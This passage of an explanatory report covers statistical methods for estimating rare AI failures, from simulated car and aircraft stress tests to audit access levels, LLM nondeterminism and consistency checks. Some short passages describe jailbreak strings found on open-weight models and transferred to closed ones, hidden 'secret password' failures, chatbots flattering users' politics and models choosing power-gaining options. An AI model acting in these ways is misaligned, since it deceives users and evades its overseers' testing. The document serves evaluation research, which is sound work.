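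### Saving the steps towards a failure

Splitting leaves the disturbances at their natural frequencies and saves the runs that have come partway to a failure. The tester starts 1,000 runs of the simulated car, and in about 10 of them glare blinds the camera. The tester saves the simulator's state at that moment in each of the 10 and starts 100 new runs from each saved state. In about 10 of these 1,000 runs, a pedestrian steps out. The tester saves those states too and starts another 1,000 runs from them, of which about 10 end in a crash.

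The estimated crash rate is (10/1,000)³, or one in a million, after about 3,000 runs instead of millions. The estimate is rough because it rests on only about 10 successes at each stage. Narrowing the margin of error to 20 per cent would take about 86,000 runs, far more than the 670 for importance sampling. But the tester doesn't need to alter probabilities or calculate weights, only to recognise when a run has moved closer to a crash.

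Engineers usually define the stages by a measurement. For two aircraft, the stages might be passing within 4,000 feet of each other, then 2,000, then 1,000. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation, a method of this type, as using a series of nested events, each more frequent than the failure. It also warns that too few samples at any stage can make the final estimate badly wrong.

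Splitting requires resets to the middle of a run, so it works in a simulator but not on a real street.

### Searching for near-collisions between aircraft

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for failures of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system, TCAS. They had a prototype as a compiled program and controlled chance events only through random seeds. Because the same sequence of seeds always produced the same flight, the researchers could return to any earlier moment by replaying it from the start.

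Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. The researchers care about likelihood because some failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane too late for you to avoid it, and this tells an engineer little about your car. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a reward built from these parts:

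- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the aircraft nearly collided
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the smallest distance between them.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so once the program has found near-collisions, it gets the highest reward for the most probable one.

The researchers took 100 starting situations from a statistical model of American air traffic built from radar data. They ran 2,000 iterations of a tree search on each situation, or about 200,000 simulated flights in total. The search controlled what the pilots did when they had no instruction to follow. It found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 situations. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react, so one aircraft began to climb when it was already below the one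 it was meant to avoid.

The search steered the aircraft towards each other, so the 18 per cent figure isn't a collision rate. Lee and colleagues cite ordinary simulations of about 6 million encounters, in which another version of ACAS X had 1.7 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, about a fifth fewer than TCAS.

Some of the failures were implausible. In one, an aircraft turned sharply while the other descended fast, which the researchers considered very unlikely in practice. The traffic model nevertheless gave this flight about twelve times the probability density of the researchers' altitude-crossing example. The realism of a search for likely failures is therefore limited by the realism of the model it uses to estimate likelihood.

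Lee and colleagues also describe a version of the method for comparing two systems. It runs a simulator for each with the same seeds and rewards disturbances that make the new system fail while the old one stays safe. This helps engineers check whether an update has introduced new failures, which a search on the new system alone would mix with failures the old system already had.

### Learning where to look from weaker versions

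The penalty for distance works because near-misses are informative. The humanoid test recorded no near-misses, so Uesato and colleagues used records of weaker versions of the system from earlier in training. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the system's stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions and ran the system only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. They repeated this with new conditions until the system failed.

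This method reduced the search for a fall to 33 runs. For simulated racing cars that had to avoid hitting walls, it reduced the typical search from about 1,000 runs to 5. Finding a collision took about a minute of computing time, plus five minutes to train the predictor, instead of 2.7 hours.

To estimate the failure rate, they combined the predictor with importance sampling, drawing each starting condition in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its predicted chance of failure. The square root gives the least variable estimate when the predictions are correct and the outcome still depends partly on chance. For the racing cars, this method took 750 runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate, compared with 11,000 for blind sampling.

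The predictor can be useful even if it gets the failure rate wrong. If it overestimates the risk of every condition tenfold, it still ranks the conditions correctly, and the weights correct the estimate. But the weaker versions must fail in ways related to the final version's failures. If training removes the old failures and leaves only a new kind, the predictor will direct tests to the wrong conditions.

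Repeating the situations that caused failures during training was less reliable. It typically took about 10,000 runs to make the humanoid fall. For one of the five humanoid agents it found no failures, because a system can learn to handle those particular situations and still have the underlying weakness. It also found no failures for the racing cars.

The count of 33 runs also excludes the nearly 300,000 training runs that supplied the examples. Uesato and colleagues already had records of those runs and could reuse them, but a hospital or regulator testing a finished product might not have such records.

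Guided search can also help researchers choose between systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid's controller. After 500,000 runs of blind sampling, 36 had never failed, so there was no basis for choosing among those 36. With the predictor, they could choose a version more than three times as robust as the one they would have chosen by blind sampling.

### Surrounding a self-driving car with difficult traffic

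In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to simulated traffic. They modelled how ordinary drivers behave from recorded driving data, then trained the cars around the self-driving car to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, when this could lead to a crash.

At each moment, at most one nearby car had an altered chance of making a dangerous move, and the others drove normally. This avoids the problem of the 21 disturbances above, because a driver whose behaviour doesn't change adds no factor to the weight of a crash.

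Training the surrounding cars was difficult because most driving contains nothing dangerous to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data. These made up 99.8 per cent of the time steps in their basic highway experiment. In a simpler task, where the surrounding cars only had to cause crashes, a program trained on all the data made no progress, but one trained only on the critical moments succeeded.

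In the basic experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Blind sampling needed 190 million tests to measure the crash rate to within 30 per cent, while with the trained traffic, about 91,000 were enough. The car crashed in about one in 300 tests with the trained traffic, compared with one in 6 million in ordinary traffic. The weights converted the higher rate into an estimate of the ordinary one. To check this estimate, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, both overall and for each type of crash.

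Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of about 2,100. Blind sampling needed about 30 crashes to reach this precision, while the guided tests needed about 290 because some crashes were weighted much more heavily than others.

More crashes did not always mean a better test. Feng and colleagues also tried training the traffic on tests generated with its latest behaviour. The crash rate rose steadily during training, but the resulting tests gave too low an estimate of how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

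The researchers then tested a real car on two closed tracks. The car drove on an empty road while its software received the positions of virtual cars, so it could "crash" without damage. It took 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one to measure the crash rate to within 30 per cent. The researchers estimate that blind sampling would have needed more than 20 million tests on each track. These figures exclude training the virtual traffic, which they did beforehand in simulated copies of the tracks.

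The estimates are unbiased only for the simulated ordinary traffic. The experiments varied the surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road, but not conditions such as the weather, so they cannot show how often the car would crash in fog.

### What has improved since

Several newer methods address weaknesses of earlier ones. One, by Moss and colleagues, searches for failures in systems that report only success or failure and have no weaker versions to learn from. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to estimate each possible test's chance of failure and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then chooses tests where the uncertainty is highest, tests on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and tests predicted to fail.

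They tried this on a neural network that detects runways in images, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. They report that the method is helping to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. However, they varied only two things, and a simulated flight involves hundreds of choices. The time to fit the model also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so fitting it to ten times as many tests takes a thousand times as long.

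Later work addresses under-coverage more directly. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* combines the stages of subset simulation with importance sampling that adjusts as results come in, and is meant for systems with several separate types of failure. An estimator that is right on average may still be far off in any one study, so *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes one with a guarantee on the size of its error for a finite number of simulations.

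*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the most recent of these methods, extends importance sampling to language models. It estimates how often a model's response to a fixed prompt would be a failure. It searches for altered response probabilities that make every kind of failing response more likely by similar factors, so that failures have nearly equal weights. In the example of the three disturbances, 670 runs were enough because every crash had the same weight. Since the method works with one prompt at a time, a tester who wants the overall failure rate also has to know how often users send each prompt.

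### Where guided search breaks down

Most guided searches need a graded signal that shows how close a run came to failing. Corso and colleagues describe a general way to get one, in which the tester writes the requirement in a formal logic and a program calculates how far each run stayed from violating it. The score can be misleading when it combines different kinds of measurement, because the one with the largest numbers may dominate. For example, if a requirement involves an altitude in thousands of feet and an angle of a few degrees, the search may be guided only by the altitude.

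Some failures give no warning. Suppose a program fails on exactly one of a million possible inputs and behaves normally on all the others, as it might if someone had built in a secret password. The tester can't learn from the results where to look next, so finding the failure takes half a million tests on average, in whatever order the tester tries the inputs. Splitting fails for the same reason if the tester can see whether the car crashed but not that glare has blinded the camera, because the tester can't tell which states to save.

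A guided search may also find the same type of failure repeatedly. A program rewarded for any near-collision gets no extra reward for finding a different kind once it has found an easy one. The researchers who attacked KataGo discovered the ring flaw only after they had patched the passing flaw and searched again. Engineers who want to repair a system therefore have to run extra searches, and those who want to estimate its failure rate get a figure that is too low because the search misses other types of failure.

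Uesato and colleagues suggest running blind sampling alongside the guided search and, if the blind sampling finds several failures, using its estimate. This at most doubles the number of tests, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for blind sampling to find.

Even guided testing can require a large number of tests for someone who cannot run them in simulation. The table shows how long the guided tests in these studies would take at one a day.

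| System and aim | Source | Blind tests | Guided tests | Guided tests at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, find a collision | Uesato and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | 5 days |
| Humanoid, find a fall | Uesato and colleagues | 110,000 | 33 | 33 days |
| Racing car, failure rate within a factor of three | Uesato and colleagues | 11,000 | 750 | 2 years |
| Humanoid, failure rate within a factor of three | Uesato and colleagues | 510,000 | 15,000 | 41 years |
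| Simulated highway, 400 metres a test, crash rate within 30% | Feng and colleagues | 190 million | 91,000 | 249 years |
| Simulated highway, 25 kilometres a test, crash rate within 30% | Feng and colleagues | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 5 years |
| Real car on a highway track with virtual traffic, crash rate within 30% | Feng and colleagues | 25 million | 156 | 5 months |

The smallest numbers of guided tests depend on a great deal of earlier simulation or training. That earlier work produced the predictor that picked out the 33 risky starting positions and trained the traffic for the 156 drives.

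A guided search that finds nothing does not prove a system is safe. In 82 of the 100 air-traffic situations, Lee and colleagues found no near-collision, and they say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed one. The 3/n rule doesn't help here because it applies only to tests drawn from ordinary use.

Clean guided tests can still be evidence against a particular kind of failure. If the three disturbances cause a crash, each altered run has a one in eight chance of crashing, so 23 clean runs are enough to rule out that crash with 95 per cent confidence. These runs provide almost no evidence about crashes with other causes. To bound the total failure rate at one in a million without assumptions about the causes, the tester still needs about 3 million clean tests from ordinary use.

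## Querying the same system again and again

Wang and colleagues could query KataGo as often as their hardware allowed, and it stayed the same until they chose a different version. Most people who test a commercial language model have to pay to use it over the internet, and the company that owns it decides what they can see, how many queries they can send per minute and when to withdraw it.

### What each level of access allows

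*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sets out which tests an auditor can run at each level of access.

| Access | What the tester sees | Searches it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, such as a paid interface | Outputs only | Fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, trial-and-error search, attacks first found on another model |
| Grey-box | Also some internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word | Also searches guided by those numbers |
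| White-box, such as the tester's own copy | Also the weights and everything the network computes | Also searches that use gradients, attacks on the network's internal state, further training, study of its mechanisms |

A gradient shows how a small change to each number in the input would change the output. Suppose a tester wants to alter a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it. If the tester has the classifier's weights, one calculation gives the gradient for the whole image. Without the weights, the tester can estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time and querying the classifier after each change. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains about 150,000 numbers, so each step of the search would take about 150,000 queries. Better estimation methods need fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues still regard many black-box attacks,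 which don't use the weights, as inefficient versions of white-box attacks, which do.

White-box access is less of an advantage with language models, because a tester can't change a word by a tiny amount, and some query-only methods compete well with white-box ones. But white-box searches also find apparently nonsensical strings that make a model misbehave, which a tester with only queries would be very unlikely to find. Such a tester can instead find a string on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began this way, much as players used the ring attack on KataGo and then on FineArt.

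Query-only access also makes it hard to show that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can collect conversations without such flattery, but the next conversation may contain it. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the network's internal state contains any trace of the user's politics. If there is no trace, the chatbot has nothing to base the flattery on. White-box access also lets auditors train the model a little further, which can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

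*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the milder view that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. It adds that AI systems are well suited to such access because they are easy to query repeatedly and their answers show how they behave in practice. The answers show this only if the auditor tests the same system that the public uses. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a company may change a model considerably in the weeks before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, and at all but the lowest, auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use.

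Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits can also keep evaluators of a released model from reaching statistically significant results. They report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for such models considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. At 50 queries a minute, an evaluator could make 504,000 queries in a week. KataGo's adversary used about 45,000 queries to plan a single game, so a week's queries would be enough for about 11 games.

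Grey-box access can save many queries. If a model gives a particular answer with a probability of one in a million, a tester who sees only outputs needs about 3 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester who sees the model's probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is from a single pass through it, although this covers only one exact wording. Companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities, since outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

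In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such restrictions, people testing similar models might never hear of a failure that someone else has already found.

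### Why the same query gets different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the server then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw depends on chance. At temperature zero the server takes the most probable token, so the same query should always get the same answer.

Models often give different outputs to the same query, even at temperature zero. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) recounts that in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent a model the same query 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different outputs.

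The lab, which Willison (2025) quotes, traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server processes several customers' queries together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. The order matters because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then builds on a different word.

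Testers with their own copy can avoid this by using software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All the outputs then match, though Morph puts the overhead at about 34 per cent. A paying customer can't do this, because the company runs the server and other customers' queries affect the batch.

Testers can still search for failures when outcomes are random, but they can't replay a failure exactly, which makes its cause harder to find. Suppose an agent deletes a file it should have kept. The tester rewords one instruction and runs the test again, and this time the file survives. If the original wording led to a deletion in only 30 per cent of runs, the file would probably have survived without the change. The tester needs about 62 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the deletion rate from 30 to 10 per cent.

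### When the system changes between tests

A provider can update a model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the name that customers use. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 tests without a failure and later learns that the provider updated the model halfway through. Only 1,500 of the tests apply to the new version, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.2 per cent, not 0.1. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends continuous automated monitoring for claims about how an interface behaves, because that behaviour can change at any time. A tester can do a simple version of this by sending the same set of queries every day and watching for changes in the failure rate.

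Old versions also become unavailable. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to models after newer ones replace them, so that others can repeat their tests. Engineers need the old version for comparisons like the one Lee and colleagues describe, which requires running both systems.

Some assistants keep notes about a user between sessions, so a tester's earlier queries can affect later results. If an assistant notes in the first session that the user keeps asking about poisons, it may refuse similar requests in the next 99 sessions. The tester would then record 99 passes, even though the assistant might not refuse a new user. Turning memory off makes the tests independent, but they can no longer reveal failures that develop over weeks of use.

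### From one failure to a failure rate

When outcomes vary, a single failed run proves only that the failure rate is above zero. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how much results can differ between attempts. Epoch AI gave AI models 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and asked for computer-checkable proofs. In the official test, with one attempt per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. Over repeated attempts it solved three more, one in two of four attempts and the others in one of three. Some of this variation may come from the larger budgets and different set-ups of the extra attempts.

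These are success rates, but the same calculation applies to failures. One failure in three runs is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any failure rate from about 1 to 91 per cent. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another set of open problems, on which the organisation runs each model four times per problem. If a tester ran a safety test four times and saw no failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 53 per cent.

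### Forecasting failures from a small test set

Running one query repeatedly gives the failure rate for that query, but a model in public use receives many different queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller test set to estimate how dangerous the worst of those queries will be.

A tester can start by measuring each test query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. One query might produce dangerous instructions once in ten million runs, and another once in ninety. If neither has done so yet, an ordinary test records two passes, although the second query is far more dangerous. The tester can estimate these probabilities by running each query many times. If the model's own probabilities are available, the tester can calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer directly.

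The next step is to convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. One in a million becomes −2.6, for instance, and one half becomes 0.37. The researchers then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Among n queries, the worst should be roughly at the level that a share 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives its score:

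ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)), gives the forecast.

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries and finds that a = −4.6 and b = −13.8. The forecasts are then as follows.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its probability of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
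| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 | 37% |

The test set covers only the first two rows, and the tester extrapolates the rest from the line. None of the 1,000 test queries is likely to fail in a single run, but among a million queries the tester should expect one that fails more than a third of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that becomes a straight line when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution, based on how language models improve with training, and check the forecasts against data.

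The line also helps to forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one of many queries fails can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, it is 63 per cent.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 of these queries on Claude models and used them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. On average, it was off by a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about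 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the researchers' method. Underestimates are the more serious error because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts were closer in a smaller experiment that counted how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers contained a key piece of harmful information, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked fairly well for harmless users. The researchers varied the standing instructions that a company might give a model and forecast the highest probability that it would choose an option such as gaining power in a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average.

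Counting answers takes many more runs than reading off probabilities. With 100 runs for each of 1,000 test queries, a tester needs 100,000 runs, enough to try 100,000 different queries once each. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on queries that are clearly not among the worst, since only the ten worst affect the line. But relying on ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

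The method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. The accuracy figures don't test this assumption, because the same model wrote both sets of queries in the same way. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The ten highest scores also don't help predict a failure that comes without warning, such as one that only a secret password triggers. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with queries from actual use, which would at least show when those queries begin to change.

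### What a million runs would cost

A single query to a chatbot usually costs very little, but an agent may make thousands of them on one task. In the Erdős test, Epoch AI limited each attempt to $300 and 72 hours, and the 68 attempts by GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000, close to the $20,400 maximum. A million attempts at those limits would cost $300 million and take about 8,200 years one after another, or about eight years with 1,000 running at once. Each game in the million-game search against KataGo cost about five cents, assuming a V100 processor rents for a dollar an hour.

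Smaller tests are expensive too. The 300 clean runs needed to bound a failure rate at 1 per cent would cost $90,000, and the 3,000 needed for 0.1 per cent would cost $900,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at its lowest level of assurance could cost $300,000 to $600,000. That entire budget would cover only 1,000 to 2,000 runs.

The most capable models are also becoming more expensive to test. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how much text models processed on three benchmarks, in science questions, mathematics and software repair. The cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3 to 18 times a year. The price per token generally fell, but newer models used so many more tokens that the total still rose. At this rate, a $300 run would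 cost $900 to $5,400 after a year, and a million such runs would cost up to $5.4 billion. The estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

However, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a million runs at today's level would cost $30 million to $60 million in a year and $3 million to $12 million in two. The evidence is weakest for software repair, the closest of the three benchmarks to an agent's work. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data on it to rule out that the price had not fallen at all.

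The fall in price also helps less when the tester needs to examine one particular model. Much of the fall comes from newer models that match an older one's score for less money. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a company changing the token price of an existing closed model, so a tester looking for flaws in such a model will probably pay about the same next year, if it is still sold. Testers with their own copy of a model benefit from cheaper hardware. If hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, a $300 run would cost about $100 after three years.

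A tester can also search for flaws in a cheaper model with similar scores and then check for them in the expensive model, which needs far fewer runs as a result. But the two models may have different flaws, and even a shared flaw can be hard to exploit in one model with an attack made for the other. For example, the KataGo adversary did poorly against Leela Zero.

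## Judging the outcome when the right answer is slow, costly or never seen

Inexpensive queries help testers find an AI system's failures only if the testers can also tell which answers are wrong. In Go, the rules determine the winner as soon as the game ends. A forecast may take years to resolve, and checking a predicted molecular structure requires a laboratory experiment. If a judge refuses a suspect bail, nobody ever learns whether the suspect would have returned for trial.

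### What it costs to check an answer

Suppose a query costs one cent and the experiment that checks the answer costs $1,000. A million queries would cost $10,000, but checking all the answers would cost $1 billion. Making the queries free would lower the total by only 0.001 per cent.

Delay slows guided search more than blind sampling. If forecasts resolve after three months, a tester can ask 10,000 questions today and judge all the answers in three months. But each round of guided search depends on the results of the last, so thirty rounds would take seven and a half years, and the provider would probably have withdrawn the model by then.

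Some outcomes never appear. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants whom a loan officer had approved. If the AI system would have approved someone the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no outcome. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

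Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. An AI system would have approved 500 of those 600, plus 150 applicants the officers refused. Of the 500, 50 defaulted. The default rate among the system's 650 approvals would be 7.7 per cent if all of the other 150 had repaid, and 30.8 per cent if none had. The range would be just as wide with a million applicants in the same proportions.

A randomised trial can settle the narrower question of whether people decide better with the system's advice. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) ran such a trial, giving judges a risk assessment of the suspect in some cases, chosen at random. The cases with and without the assessment should therefore contain about the same share of suspects who would behave well if released. If judges with the assessment release 20 more of these people, they must also be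 wrongly holding 20 fewer, so the comparison does not require knowing what any detained suspect would have done. The assessments did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model made them worse. For a system deciding alone, D'Amour explains, such a trial gives only a range of possible accuracy, but this can be enough if the whole range lies above or below the judge's accuracy.

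### Contradictions as evidence of error

A consistency check compares a system's answers to related questions, so it can find errors even when the right answer is unknown. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that put Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50 per cent. Whatever the true chance was, the model should have given Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive it to win the tournament.

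The general rule uses a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers. They must be chosen so that

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the questions, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds for their true answers.

Suppose that whenever questions x₁, x₂, … satisfy a condition P, their correct answers must satisfy a condition Q. The tester looks for questions that satisfy P but for which the system's answers, f(x₁), f(x₂), …, break Q. At least one of those answers must be wrong. Checking Q usually takes only a line of arithmetic, so the tester can search as fast as the system answers. Software engineers have long used the same idea, called metamorphic testing, for programs whose correct output they don't know.

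### Testing a chess program move by move

The result of a chess game shows which program played better overall, but not which moves were mistakes. When a program is stronger than any human, human experts cannot reliably identify its mistakes either. Fluri and colleagues therefore tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program related in design to KataGo, with rules that a beginner could verify. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

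They used these checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it.
- If a player makes the move that Leela considers best, the rating should barely change.
- If White and Black swap positions, the rating should stay the same for the player who has taken over that position.
- If there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

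The first three checks used 400,000 positions from a database of real games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them for the last check and compared seven rotations and reflections of each. Leela searched 400 positions before giving each rating.

| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
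|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

About 180 of the generated positions had a difference greater than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. Some of the errors mattered for play. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate, so once Black had made it, Leela put Black's chance of winning at zero.

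Letting Leela search eight times as long reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, a superhuman program with a different kind of search, also failed every type of check on some positions.

Judging each position took so little compute that the researchers could also guide the search. They looked for pawnless positions with the largest contradictions using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most promising candidates and varies them to make new ones. With Leela searching 1,600 positions per rating, the first run found differences above 0.75 in 0.09 per cent of positions, nine times the rate for random positions. Two further runs gave 0.2 and 0.08 per cent. The genetic search found fewer small contradictions than random sampling did, with 8.9 per cent of positions differing by more than 0.05, compared with 15 per cent. Its results are therefore little help in estimating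 how often Leela contradicts itself in general.

### Older language models as forecasters and judges

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events that would resolve in 2024 or later. These language models date from 2022 and 2023 and are now far behind the best. In 10.9 per cent of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. At least one probability in each such pair must be off by more than 10 percentage points, however the event turns out.

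GPT-4 also gave clearly different answers to reworded versions of 12.5 per cent of questions, and 16 per cent of its forecasts for quantities such as sporting records moved the wrong way over time. It did worst on a rule about conditional probabilities, which it clearly broke in 58.8 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo's failure rates ranged from 31 to 69 per cent. Repeating identical questions showed that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the clear contradictions between rewordings.

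To test bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and made ten altered copies of each, with a criminal record that was plainly better or worse. For 78 suspects, or 5 per cent, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. One of these decisions must be wrong, whatever the suspect would have done on release. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the rate was fairly low because each record contained only a few facts, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule consistently. The rule may still be a bad one, since a model that refused everybody bail would pass the check.

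The wording of an input can matter a great deal. A separate model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its verdict only when the model was already nearly undecided. But when researchers used the model's internal workings to find and reword the fact it relied on most, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped.

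### Whether inconsistent forecasters are also less accurate

A contradiction proves that an error exists, but a tester may also want to know whether a system with fewer contradictions is more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions with outcomes that could be looked up. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

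The table shows the correlation between the size of a forecaster's contradictions and its Brier score. A value of 1 would mean that the two rise together along a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

| Check | Questions from prediction websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
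| "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and no less likely than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Reworded questions get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on MMLU, a general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations the researchers report, so it may be partly luck, although the same check gave 0.69 to 0.87 on the other data and measure. On the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more about opposites were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The combined checks predicted accuracy only a little better than an exam unrelated to forecasting, which fits the researchers' remark that better models tend to be better at both. A second way of measuring contradictions did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

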